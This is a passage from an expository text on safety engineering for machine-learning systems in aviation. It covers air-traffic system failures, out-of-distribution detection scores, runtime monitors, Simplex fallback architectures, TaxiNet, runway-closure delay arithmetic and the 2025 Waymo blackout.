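Engineers knew immediately that FPRSA-R had stopped, but they needed more than four hours to isolate the cause. The messaging system that supplied the flight plans kept each plan at the front of a queue until FPRSA-R confirmed that it had been processed. FPRSA-R could not process the faulty plan, so whenever engineers restarted it, it received the same plan and stopped again. They had paused new messages without realising that the faulty plan was outside the paused queue.

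The on-site engineers first tried a restart, then called a specialist who was at home for the public holiday. Attempts to fix the problem remotely failed, and he reached the site more than three hours after the failure. NATS contacted the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, only after four hours. Its staff understood how the two systems worked together and found a solution within about half an hour.

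Meanwhile, staff entered flight data by hand, at about 60 plans an hour compared with 700 to 800 in a normal busy period. The system stored four hours of flight data, but the data became less accurate as flights changed their routes and times. NATS limited UK traffic to 360 flights an hour at 11:00, then to 60, and finally to 30 at 13:00. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and the last restrictions ended at 18:03.

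More than 1,500 flights were cancelled, according to iTnews. The CAA estimates that cancellations affected about 300,000 passengers, delays of over three hours another 95,000, and shorter delays at least 300,000 more. Some people did not get home until the following weekend. The panel put the likely total cost at £75 million to £100 million, of which airlines paid about £65 million. NATS found no safety incidents resulting from the failure, so the shutdown achieved its main purpose.

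### Silence compared with shutdown

Neither system broke down in the usual sense. ASDE-X gave no alert because it could not establish tracks, and FPRSA-R disconnected after it produced an impossible route. The two failures differed mainly in how people found out about them.

| | ASDE-X at LaGuardia | FPRSA-R in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| First warning that the system had failed | None before the collision | Immediate alerts to engineers |
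| When others learned of it | At a public briefing two days later | Supervisors after 51 minutes; EUROCONTROL after 2 hours 11 minutes |
| Time to find the cause | Within two days | Nearly four and a half hours to isolate the plan |
| Harm | Two deaths and 39 injuries, with several other contributing factors | Over 700,000 passengers affected; £75 million to £100 million |

Comparing the harm in the two cases is not a fair way to judge the two designs, since an alert might not have prevented the LaGuardia collision. But silence has a particular danger, because a controller can't tell from it whether the runway is safe or the software has lost track of a truck. If an alarm normally catches nearly every conflict, silence is good evidence that there is none. With the convoy, silence was almost useless as evidence, and nothing alerted the controller to the change. The lack of new bird reports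 at Calgary in 1993 was misleading in a similar way.

A shutdown is easier to notice, but the companies affected may still not hear about it promptly. Several airlines and airports complained that NATS had told them too little and too late, and one group of regional airports learned of the failure from the BBC. Airlines wanted an early warning even if engineers might fix the problem before it caused delays. NATS worried that such warnings could cause more disruption than they prevented. Airlines would then face the same problem with false alarms that controllers do.

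Shutting down also requires a safe alternative and enough time to use it. NATS could use stored data, have staff enter plans by hand and keep aircraft on the ground. The LaGuardia controller had 17 seconds between the truck's first movement and the collision. Switching off all of ASDE-X when it lost track of the convoy would have made matters worse, because the system also controlled the red lights, which were working.

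A limited warning that tracking had become unreliable on one taxiway would have been more useful. It could have appeared while the convoy was still waiting for clearance, so the controller would have known not to rely on the alarm there. Its value would depend on how often vehicles bunch together in ordinary operations, since controllers may start to ignore a warning that appears every few minutes.

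The runway classifier described earlier would probably fail like ASDE-X rather than FPRSA-R, because it would label the gulls without raising an error. FPRSA-R stopped only because its programmers had included a rule that an aircraft cannot leave UK airspace before entering it. Developers can add similar rules around a trained model, but a rule that detects a wrong "clear" from the image alone is much harder to write.

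## Detecting that an input is unfamiliar

It is hard to write a rule that catches a wrong "clear" from the image alone, so developers often add a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether people can trust another component. The monitor scores each input or output and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A good monitor for the runway classifier would flag the picture of the gulls before anyone relied on the label.

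Developers usually set the threshold using only familiar data, because they have few examples of what the monitor should catch. A common choice is to accept 95% of familiar inputs. At an airport with 900 takeoffs and landings a day and one image for each, the other 5% would cause 45 false alarms daily. A looser threshold would cause fewer false alarms but would also let more unfamiliar inputs through.

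### Operating domain, training data and output

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they check. Some check whether the system is inside its operating domain, the stated conditions it is meant to work in. For example, if designers intended the runway camera for daylight, a light sensor can detect when it is too dark. These monitors mostly apply fixed rules to measurements, so engineers can verify them much like other software. They work only for conditions that someone has written down and a sensor can measure.

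Other monitors compare the input with the training data. A picture of gulls taken at noon may be well within the operating domain but unlike any picture the classifier was trained on.

A monitor can also check whether the model's internal values or output are plausible after the model has processed an input. If the classifier switches between "clear" and "occupied" ten times in ten seconds, some of those labels are almost certainly wrong, even if the pictures look ordinary. Dario and colleagues call this out-of-model-scope monitoring, and define a model's scope as the inputs it gets right. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) instead counts an input as in scope only if the model's internal values contain the features on which its predictions are known to depend. An image could look normal and produce a confident answer, yet fail this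 check because the network had picked up no runway features.

### Four scores

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence, the highest percentage that softmax gives to any label. If *s*ₖ is the score for label *k*, then:

confidence = max over *k* of exp(*s*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

One way to detect an unfamiliar input is to raise an alarm when the classifier's confidence is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that this confidence is misleading as a measure of certainty but still useful for ranking inputs. Their classifier of handwritten digits labelled random noise with an average confidence of 91%, but about 90% of the time it was more confident about a randomly chosen digit than about a randomly chosen noise image.

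Energy uses the same scores without turning them into percentages:

*E* = −ln Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

Training tends to lower the energy of familiar examples, so high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. Unlike softmax confidence, energy depends on the size of the scores as well as the differences between them. Scores of 2 and 1 give the same 73% confidence as scores of −8 and −9, but the first pair has an energy of −2.3 and the second 7.7. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) tested both methods on a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, softmax confidence wrongly accepted an average of 51% of unfamiliar images across six collections, and energy accepted 33%.

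Further training on a large set of assorted photographs, used as examples of unfamiliar inputs, cut this to 3%. This big improvement depends on having suitable photographs. The training also requires target energies for familiar and unfamiliar images, which *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on plant diseases, set from its own data instead of reusing the published values. Energy also does not remove the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues described. If a network's highest score keeps growing as an input gets stranger, its energy keeps falling and the input looks more and more familiar.

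The other two scores measure distance. They use the network's features, a list of numbers *z* that it computes from the image just before the label scores. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, calculate the average features *μ* of each label and a matrix Σ that describes how the features normally spread around those averages. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest label is:

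*D*² = min over *k* of (*z* − *μ*ₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*ₖ)

With a single feature of standard deviation *σ*, this is ((*z* − *μ*)/*σ*)², the square of the number of standard deviations from the average. The method assumes that each label's features follow a bell-shaped distribution, and that these distributions differ only in their averages.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested that assumption on real features and found that it failed. Their score makes no assumption about shape. It rescales every feature list to length 1 and measures the distance from the new image to its *k*-th closest training image:

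*r* = ‖*z* − *z*₍ₖ₎‖

In one test, *k* was 50, so a single odd training image nearby could not make a strange input look familiar. The monitor has to store the features of the training images, but modern software can search very large collections of them in milliseconds.

### Why the scores disagree

Suppose the runway classifier reduces each picture to one feature, *z*, which averages 0 for pictures of a clear runway and 4 for pictures of an occupied one, each with a standard deviation of 1. If both labels are equally common in training, the score for "occupied" minus the score for "clear" is 4*z* − 8. The softmax monitor raises an alarm when confidence is below 90%, and the Mahalanobis monitor raises one when *D*² is above 9, or three standard deviations.

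| Picture | *z* | Label and confidence | *D*² | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty runway | 0.5 | Clear, 99.8% | 0.25 | Neither |
| Distant truck | 2.2 | Occupied, 69% | 3.24 | Softmax only |
| Gulls | −4 | Clear, over 99.99% | 16 | Mahalanobis only |

The truck lies between the two averages, so the classifier is unsure of the label, but the picture is not unusual. The gulls are far from both averages, on the side away from "occupied", so the classifier is almost certain of a wrong answer. Confidence depends on the distance to the boundary between the labels, while *D*² depends on the distance to the examples. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) supports this explanation with experiments indicating that the Mahalanobis score does not depend on the classifier's confidence. An airport could run both monitors, but it would then get false alarms from both.

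If the gulls had produced a feature value of 0.3 instead of −4, neither monitor would have flagged them. A network trained only to separate trucks from bare tarmac need not learn a feature that responds to birds, and a monitor that measures distances between features cannot detect differences that those features don't capture.

The benchmark results also depend on which unfamiliar images are used. Sun and colleagues trained a network on the same kind of small photographs as Liu's team, then tested it on five other collections. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted using each score, with the threshold again set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

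| Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 60% | 54% | 9% | 28% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 45% | 10% | 68% | 19% |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 55% | 28% | 6% | 25% |
| Textures | 66% | 55% | 23% | 27% |
| Places (Places365) | 62% | 43% | 84% | 48% |
| Average | 58% | 38% | 38% | 29% |

Mahalanobis distance and energy have the same average, but Mahalanobis did best on house numbers and worst on LSUN, where energy did best. A developer who tested on only one of these collections would therefore choose a different score depending on which one it was. Nearest-neighbour distance came second on all five collections and had the best average, so it is a sensible default when nobody knows what the unfamiliar input will look like, but it still missed nearly half of the images of places. These results don't show how well any score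 would detect gulls on a runway, because a flock changes only a small part of a familiar scene, while most of the test images differ from the training data as a whole.

### Monitors for a landing camera

Dario and colleagues tested all three kinds of monitor on a small neural network that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. In a working system, other software could use the runway's location in the picture to calculate the aircraft's position. The researchers used only stored images, and the monitors did nothing beyond accepting or rejecting each one.

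The images came from LARD, a public collection that includes synthetic views made with Google Earth Studio. Of its 12,212 training images, 7,868 met the team's limits on the aircraft's position and angle. The team trained the detector on 6,410 of these, showing 22 runways, and used the remaining 1,458, from five other runways, to check its progress. The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways.

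The operating-domain monitor applied fixed rules. The aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and near the normal approach path, with limits on how far it could roll, pitch or turn. The written operating domain also required clear daylight, but the monitor could not check this because the data did not include weather.

The training-data monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges, and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are). It rejected an image if any of these was at the extreme end of the range found in training. For the model-scope monitor, the team collected the network's internal values for correct detections in training, sorted them into groups, and drew a box around each group, bounded by its highest and lowest values. A new detection whose values fell outside every box caused a rejection.

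The team counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway, placed it badly or reported one that was not there. The placement standard was strict, requiring the area shared by the predicted and true outlines to be at least 70% of the total area they covered. The team defined a monitor's safety gain as the share of images that are errors it caught, its residual hazard as the share that are errors it missed, and its availability cost as the share that are correct results it rejected. The last column of the table shows missed errors as a share of accepted images.

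| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Training data | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Operating domain and model scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

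Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting 41% at random would have caught 41% of the errors. The error rate was 17.7% on the images they accepted, only slightly lower than the 20.2% on all images. Only the model-scope monitor did much better than chance by itself, catching 20% of the errors while rejecting 11% of the images. The monitors' combined gain is nearly the sum of their individual gains, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement one another. They may well do so, but the same pattern would appear with monitors that rejected images at random.

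The operating-domain monitor is supposed to reject images from outside the stated conditions, even when the detector is right about them.

A second experiment made the same pictures brighter, blurred or noisy, or added fog or a frosted-glass effect, each at three strengths. The training-data monitor rejected every image with medium or heavy ordinary blur and almost every image with light noise, although the detector was still right about 68% of the lightly noisy ones. With a medium frosted-glass effect, the monitor caught only 16% of the detector's errors. The researchers consider a high rejection rate acceptable because such corruption is rare. Rejecting foggy images is easier to justify because the written operating domain already excluded fog.

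The model-scope monitor did poorly on corrupted images. With heavy noise, the detector failed on 82% of the images, and the monitor caught only 6% of those failures while rejecting nearly half of the correct results. One likely reason is that the monitor examines detections, so it has nothing to examine when the detector misses the runway completely.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct results for safety-critical use. They chose simple monitors to illustrate their categories, so better ones may reject fewer. The study used only synthetic images and treated each one separately, whereas a real system could compare successive frames. It tested changes to whole pictures but did not test new objects. A distant flock would hardly alter a picture's overall brightness or saturation, so the training-data monitor would probably accept the picture.

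### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

Even a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs perfectly may raise an alarm for every image of the runway after the first snow of winter, although the runway is operating normally. It would raise no alarm for a truck crossing in front of a landing jet, because both objects are familiar.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured how many of a classifier's errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss. They knew which test images were unfamiliar, so they could calculate this without building the detector. They used 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two networks. In most of the tests with entirely new kinds of object, the detector would have missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. When the researchers altered familiar images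 instead, for example by blurring them, it would have missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

Guérin and colleagues also argue that "unfamiliar" has no natural boundary. As they brightened a set of test pictures in steps, the classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. It is a matter of choice whether the pictures it labelled with 80% accuracy count as unfamiliar, but each label is either right or wrong. They therefore recommend judging monitors by the classifier errors those monitors catch.

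This also led them to an easy improvement, which was to build the monitor without any training images that the network mislabels. A monitor that treats these images as normal will accept similar mistakes later. Leaving them out raised the average share of errors that one monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false alarms. The landing-camera team used the same method when they built their boxes.

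Even a correct label measures runway safety only indirectly. A classifier can correctly label a runway "occupied" while a controller clears a jet to land on it. To catch that, a monitor needs a description of what makes a situation dangerous.

### Learning rules from incidents

*World2Rules* (Wang, Patrikar and Scherer, 2026) describes a system from Carnegie Mellon University that learns such descriptions as rules people can read. Under one rule, there is a conflict if one aircraft is landing on a runway while another is crossing it. The rules would serve as warnings, and someone else would decide how to respond.

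The system learns in several steps:

1. A language model reads incident reports and turns each into simple facts, such as which aircraft was landing and on which runway. A vision-language model does the same for pictures of routine airport traffic.
2. The software checks each set of facts and discards it after three failed attempts to produce a valid one.
3. It pairs each incident with a routine scene. A logic program then searches for a rule that covers the incident and excludes the routine scene, and the software drops the pair if no such rule exists.
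4. It combines the pairs one at a time. If no set of rules fits all the examples so far, it removes examples from the newest pair or drops the pair.
5. It deletes any rule that covers fewer than a fifth as many incidents as the best-supported rule.

The logic program discards facts that fit no consistent rule, which protects against invented or contradictory facts from the language models. It may also discard a true but unusual incident, because such an incident fits badly with the others. Deleting weakly supported rules has the same drawback, because few incidents will support a rule for a rare kind of conflict.

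World2Rules learned 15 rules from 300 incident reports. The researchers tested the rules on 38 scenarios, 28 from real runway incidents and ten that they constructed, with 44 dangerous pairs of aircraft and 44 safe ones. The rules flagged 39 of the dangerous pairs and none of the safe ones, for an F1 score of 94.0%. Rules that GPT-4o wrote directly from the reports scored 70.4%, and rules from a single pass of the logic program scored 50.8%. When World2Rules learned from only ten reports, its rules flagged 16 of the 44 dangerous pairs.

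These are good results from little data, but the test was small. By the rule of three, no false alarms in 44 safe cases is compatible with a false alarm rate of nearly 7%, or about 61 a day on the example runway. The team also entered the facts of each scenario by hand, so the test did not include errors in surveillance data. The rule about crossing would have described the LaGuardia collision exactly, if the software counted the fire truck as one of the moving parties. But the software would have needed a reliable track of the truck to apply the rule, and ASDE-X did not have one.

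*World2Rules Learns Patterns of Unsafe Aircraft Behavior and Explains Potential Risks* (Lindahl, 2026), a news article from the university, describes how the system might work in practice. Another program would predict where aircraft are going, and World2Rules would check the predictions and name the rule that a future conflict would break. Naming the rule is more useful than giving an unfamiliarity score, such as 16 against a threshold of 9, because a controller who hears that a jet is landing on a runway that another is crossing knows where to look.

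World2Rules could not warn about the gulls. Experts fixed its vocabulary in advance at 13 terms, which cover landing, taking off, crossing, waiting and the layout of the runways. None of the terms describes a bird, so the system could not learn a rule about birds from any number of incident reports. An unfamiliarity score can in principle rise in response to something nobody has named, but only if the input contains some trace of it, and aircraft positions alone would not show the gulls.

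### How many alarms would be real

Now suppose an airport has a monitor that does receive a picture of the flock and detects it 95% of the time, with false alarms in only 1% of ordinary movements. Let *p* be the share of movements with a flock present, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is:

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*a*)

If a flock is present in 1 of 10,000 movements, the share of alarms that are real is 0.000095 / (0.000095 + 0.009999), or 0.94%. At 900 movements a day, the controller would get about nine false alarms a day and one true alarm every 12 days.

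The usual benchmark measures do not show this problem. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured the chance that a familiar input outranks an unfamiliar one. For this monitor it would be about 97%, in the band they tentatively label "excellent". This figure does not change with the number of flocks, and they warn that the measure is not ideal when one class is much rarer than the other. World2Rules' F1 score comes from equal numbers of dangerous and safe cases, so it would be lower in ordinary traffic if the rules produced even a few false alarms.

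For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 movements. An airport could support that claim at the 95% level with about 31,600 ordinary movements, or 35 days of traffic, without a false alarm. Testing the detection rate would take much longer. The monitor would have to detect about 60 flocks in a row to show that it misses fewer than 5% of them, which would take nearly two years on the same runway.

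The calculation also assumes one check per movement. A camera monitor that scored a picture every second, with the same 1% rate, would raise 864 false alarms a day. Requiring several alarms in a row would filter out those caused by brief glitches, but low sun on a wet runway can keep causing false alarms for half an hour.

Other information can make an alarm more credible. If flocks are ten times as common on summer mornings, about 9% of alarms at those times will be real. A second monitor helps more. If two monitors have the same rates, err independently and must agree before an alarm sounds, 47% of alarms will be real and the pair will still detect 90% of flocks. False alarms would then occur about once every 11 days. But two scores computed from the same camera image are unlikely to fail independently, and fog can cause an ordinary camera and an infrared one to fail together. The errors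 of a camera and a radar that scans the runway surface would be closer to independent.

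## Falling back to a safe action

When a monitor raises an alarm, the system needs a safer action to switch to. Runtime assurance means designing that action and the switch in advance, so that people can use a component they could not fully verify. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller, possibly a neural network, runs the system most of the time. A safety controller does less but is simple enough for engineers to verify. A monitor checks the system's state, and a switching rule determines which controller is in charge. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

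The safety controller does not have to do the complex controller's job, and on a taxiing aircraft it might only be able to brake. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, meaning that the learned controller proposes actions but can carry them out only while the monitor's checks pass.

### Switching early enough

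The switch has to happen while the safety controller can still prevent harm. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the safety controller can take over from there and keep the system within its limits from then on. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give a version of this condition that a computer can check by simulating the backup action. Let *φ*(*θ*, *x*) be the state the system reaches from *x* after *θ* seconds of the backup action, and let *h* be a measure that is zero or more whenever the system is within its limits. Then *x* is recoverable if:

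*h*(*φ*(*θ*, *x*)) ≥ 0 for every *θ* from 0 to *T*, and *φ*(*T*, *x*) is in *C*

*C* is a set of states, such as steady level flight, in which the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely.

The rule also needs a margin, because the complex controller stays in charge until the next check. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a test of whether the system would break a limit if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the safety controller then took over for good. If it would, the system switches to the safety controller immediately.

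Suppose an aircraft is taxiing at 10 metres per second towards a parked truck, and its safety controller can brake at 2 metres per second squared. If *v* is the speed, *a* the braking rate and Δ*t* the time between checks, then:

switching distance = *v*² / 2*a* + *v* × Δ*t*

With one check per second, this is 25 + 10, or 35 metres. If the monitor only advises a pilot, who takes five seconds to respond, the distance grows to 85 metres.

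All of this assumes that the monitor knows where the truck is. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If no sensor detects the truck, the brakes stay off. Similarly, a Simplex system that received only aircraft positions would miss the gulls.

Flight tests show that the method can work well when engineers know the limits and can measure the aircraft's state. Singletary and colleagues installed their system, Guardrails, on a modified F-16 and ran 14 test scenarios in five flights. It supervised a human pilot who deliberately tried to exceed limits on altitude, acceleration and position, and it kept the aircraft within them every time. Guardrails blends the pilot's commands with a backup manoeuvre, which gets more weight as the aircraft approaches a limit, so the pilot keeps partial control. Unlike an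 altitude limit, which is a fixed number, a runway's safety can change when a flock lands.

### TaxiNet and the taxiing tests

TaxiNet is an experimental neural network from Boeing that helps steer an aircraft along a taxiway. It estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle at which it is pointing from a camera image, and a conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

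*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a Collins Aerospace demonstration that added monitors to a learned taxiing system of this kind. According to Assured Autonomy, the research programme's website, the team used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. Three monitors estimated the aircraft's position without machine learning, one from GPS, one from conventional image processing and one from inertial sensors. The system used the estimate with the highest confidence, then chose between normal speed, slow and halt. Going slowly shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft stops on the runway less often.

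The team deliberately used badly trained networks. One had seen only morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, while another had seen only afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer's slides don't include the number of runs or failures, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how reliably. Cofer also raises the question, which applies to any Simplex system, of whether engineers can build monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network itself.

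*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) reports results for a different check on TaxiNet, one that looks for patterns inside the network that tend to accompany errors. Of 11,108 images, 82.1% passed. The network put the aircraft's heading in the right one of three categories for 70% of all images and 76% of those that passed. By the paper's counts, the check caught 1,143 of 3,333 heading errors, or 34%. That is clearly better than rejecting 18% of the images at random, but nearly a quarter of the accepted headings were still wrong.

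When an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated that aborting would be very rare. If each image has an independent 17.9% chance of failing and the limit is ten, the chance of ten failures in a row is about 1 in 30 million. But successive images from one camera often fail together, so the real rate of aborts could be much higher.

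The analysis also assumes no distribution shift, but TaxiNet is sensitive to light. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports how TaxiNet classified aircraft that were on the centreline and pointing straight ahead. In bright images, it classified 964 correctly and 44 as turned to one side. In dark images, it classified 499 correctly and 621 as turned to one side.

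Newer work tries to allow for such errors before choosing an action. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) describes a shield, a component that blocks actions that may be unsafe. It tracks where the aircraft might be and allows an action only if the probability that it is acceptable meets a chosen minimum. Suppose turning left is safe unless the aircraft is near the left edge, and the minimum is 95%. If limited test data put the chance that the aircraft is clear of the edge between 90% and 98%, the shield uses the lower figure and blocks the turn.

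In tests on TaxiNet and three other tasks, this approach and its variants were safer than existing methods. The version with a formal guarantee was too slow for the largest models. The guarantee also holds only if the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges, so a shield built from bright images could still allow unsafe turns in the dark. A shield may also block every action, which is acceptable on a quiet taxiway but not on final approach.

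### What the two jets can do

An aircraft can usually stop and wait while taxiing, but not in flight. Cofer's slides list the decisions to go around or reject a take-off as further challenge problems. In a tower today, any monitor would only advise on these decisions.

| Action | Time limit | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the first jet | Before its take-off roll begins | If it is already on the runway, it blocks the second jet |
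| Reject the take-off | Before the speed above which it may be unable to stop on the runway | Running off the end, or stopping in the second jet's way |
| Send the second jet around | Before it touches down, and preferably much earlier | Hitting birds at high engine power, or conflict with the first jet if it has taken off |
| Close the runway | Useful for later flights, but usually too slow for these two | Queues, extra fuel use and diversions to other airports |

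These actions also limit one another. The first jet is turning onto the runway when the gulls land, so if it holds there, the second jet can't land unless the first taxis off in time. The safest combination is probably to hold the first jet and send the second around early, which leaves only one aircraft climbing.

How early the monitor must see the flock depends on how quickly the monitor, controller and crew respond. Suppose the monitor needs 5 seconds to confirm the flock, the controller 10 seconds to notice the alarm and speak, and the crew 10 seconds to respond. If the airport requires the climb to begin at least 15 seconds before the jet reaches the start of the runway, the monitor must have the flock in view when the jet is still 40 seconds away, or about 1.6 nautical miles at 140 knots. The second jet starts 77 seconds away, which leaves 37 seconds to spare.

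An early go-around also lowers the risk of a bird strike. On a normal approach, a jet 1.6 nautical miles out is about 500 feet up, and even after descending a little during the delay, it should pass well above gulls on the ground. A jet that starts to climb just above the runway could hit the gulls as they take off.

The airport could also reverse the default and require a go-around unless the monitor has confirmed a clear runway by a certain point. That would protect against a monitor that fails silently, as ASDE-X did at LaGuardia. But fog or a broken camera would then force every arriving plane to go around.

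### The cost of a five-minute closure

Closing the runway for a few minutes sounds like a small price for safety, but on a busy runway the delay lasts much longer than the closure. The example runway handles 900 flights a day, which over 18 hours is one every 72 seconds. Suppose it can handle one every 66 seconds at most. If *c* is the length of the closure, *d* the time between scheduled flights and *s* the shortest time between flights that the runway can manage, then:

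flights waiting when the runway reopens = *c* / *d* = 300 / 72 ≈ 4.2

rate at which the queue shrinks = 1/*s* − 1/*d* = 1/66 − 1/72 ≈ 0.00126 flights per second

time to clear the queue = (*c* / *d*) / (1/*s* − 1/*d*) = *c* × *s* / (*d* − *s*) = 300 × 66 / 6 = 3,300 seconds

The queue therefore takes 55 minutes to clear after the runway reopens. About 50 flights are delayed by an average of two and a half minutes each, or about two hours in total.

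This assumes that flights arrive at an even rate, that take-offs and landings take equal time, that the runway returns to full capacity at once and that nobody cancels or diverts. The time needed to clear the queue depends most on spare capacity. With a flight every 90 seconds instead of every 72, the queue would clear in under 14 minutes. With one every 68 seconds, it would take 2 hours 45 minutes.

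False alarms make such a closure hard to justify as an automatic response. If each false alarm caused an hour of disruption, the hypothetical monitor that produced nine a day would delay flights for half of the 18-hour day. A smaller first step would be to pause traffic for 30 seconds while someone looks at the runway. The resulting queue would clear in five and a half minutes. This pause is similar to the "slow" command in the taxiing demonstration, but it works only if someone can see the flock and there is still time to send an arriving jet around.

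### Planning for a wrong forecast

Flow managers can reduce the cost of lost capacity by holding flights on the ground before they depart. They must first forecast how many aircraft each airport can handle, and the forecast may be wrong. In *Integrated Prediction and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Air Traffic Management*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a method that allows for forecast errors. A neural network forecasts capacity, and a conventional optimisation program then proposes the delays. The team tested the plans only on past schedules.

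The network used weather and runway data to estimate the probability of each possible capacity over the next 12 hours, in 15-minute steps. Its estimates were too confident. At most airports, the range that should have contained the actual capacity 90% of the time did so only 45–75% of the time.

The planner therefore considers a set of distributions close to the forecast. To measure how far apart two distributions are, it finds the way of turning one into the other that gives the smallest total when each amount of probability moved is multiplied by the distance it moves. Suppose the forecast gives a 70% chance of 10 landings in a period and a 30% chance of 6, and no other number is possible. Moving 10% of the probability from 10 landings to 6 gives a distance of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. If the set has a radius of 0.4, the worst distribution in it gives a 60% chance of 10 landings and a 40% chance of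 6, and average capacity falls from 8.8 to 8.4.

If *u* is a plan, *P* a distribution and *S* the set, the planner solves:

minimise over *u*: cost of planned delays(*u*) + max over *P* in *S* of average cost of later delays(*u*, *P*)

This is distributionally robust optimisation. With a radius of zero, it becomes ordinary stochastic planning, which assumes the forecast probabilities are correct. A larger radius makes the planner hold more flights on the ground in advance to avoid longer queues on taxiways and in the air. Wu and colleagues assumed that delays in these queues cost three times as much as planned delays on the ground.

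The study used 2019 data for 30 large US airports and tested six days on which the forecasts had been too optimistic. It created artificial capacity shortfalls for each day. The table shows how much the robust plan saved compared with the stochastic one.

| Actual capacity below forecast by | Reduction in delay cost |
|---|---|
| 10% | −0.1% to 0.8% |
| 20% | 3.4% to 5.7% |
| 30% | 7.3% to 10.9% |
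| 40% | 9.0% to 14.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% to 15.6% |

The robust plan was also about 40–46% cheaper than one that assumed the best possible capacity, but that is an easy plan to beat.

These savings are probably close to the most the method could achieve on those days. Wu and colleagues reported the radius that worked best for each shortfall, but a flow manager would have to choose one without knowing how large the shortfall would be. When the forecast was right, a larger radius only increased the cost. The artificial shortfalls also affected all 30 airports at once, while a flock usually closes one runway.

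The method has an advantage for rare events because the planner doesn't need to know why capacity might fall, whether from gulls, snow or a disabled aircraft. But the delays have to be in place before flights depart, so the plan can shorten the queue after a closure, though it can't help the second jet.

### When the whole fleet needs help at once

A fallback that works for one vehicle may fail when hundreds need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and affected roughly 130,000 residents, according to Reuters' *Waymo to update software after San Francisco power outage snarls self-driving vehicles* (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis, which use machine learning and make most driving decisions themselves, can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation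 first. A Reuters report carried by LexisNexis describes a team of human "fleet response" agents who respond to the cars.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, the outage caused a spike in requests, and the backlog delayed some responses and added to congestion. The company then paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

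Independent reports were blunter about the effects. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported that cars froze in the middle of rides across the city, and *Waymos Caused Chaos During San Francisco Power Outage* (AP, 2025) reported that many blocked streets. At least one city official said the cars had impeded emergency vehicles, according to *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025). Waymo didn't say in its account how many cars stalled, how many requests they made or how long they waited, so we can't calculate a success rate from the 7,000 crossings.

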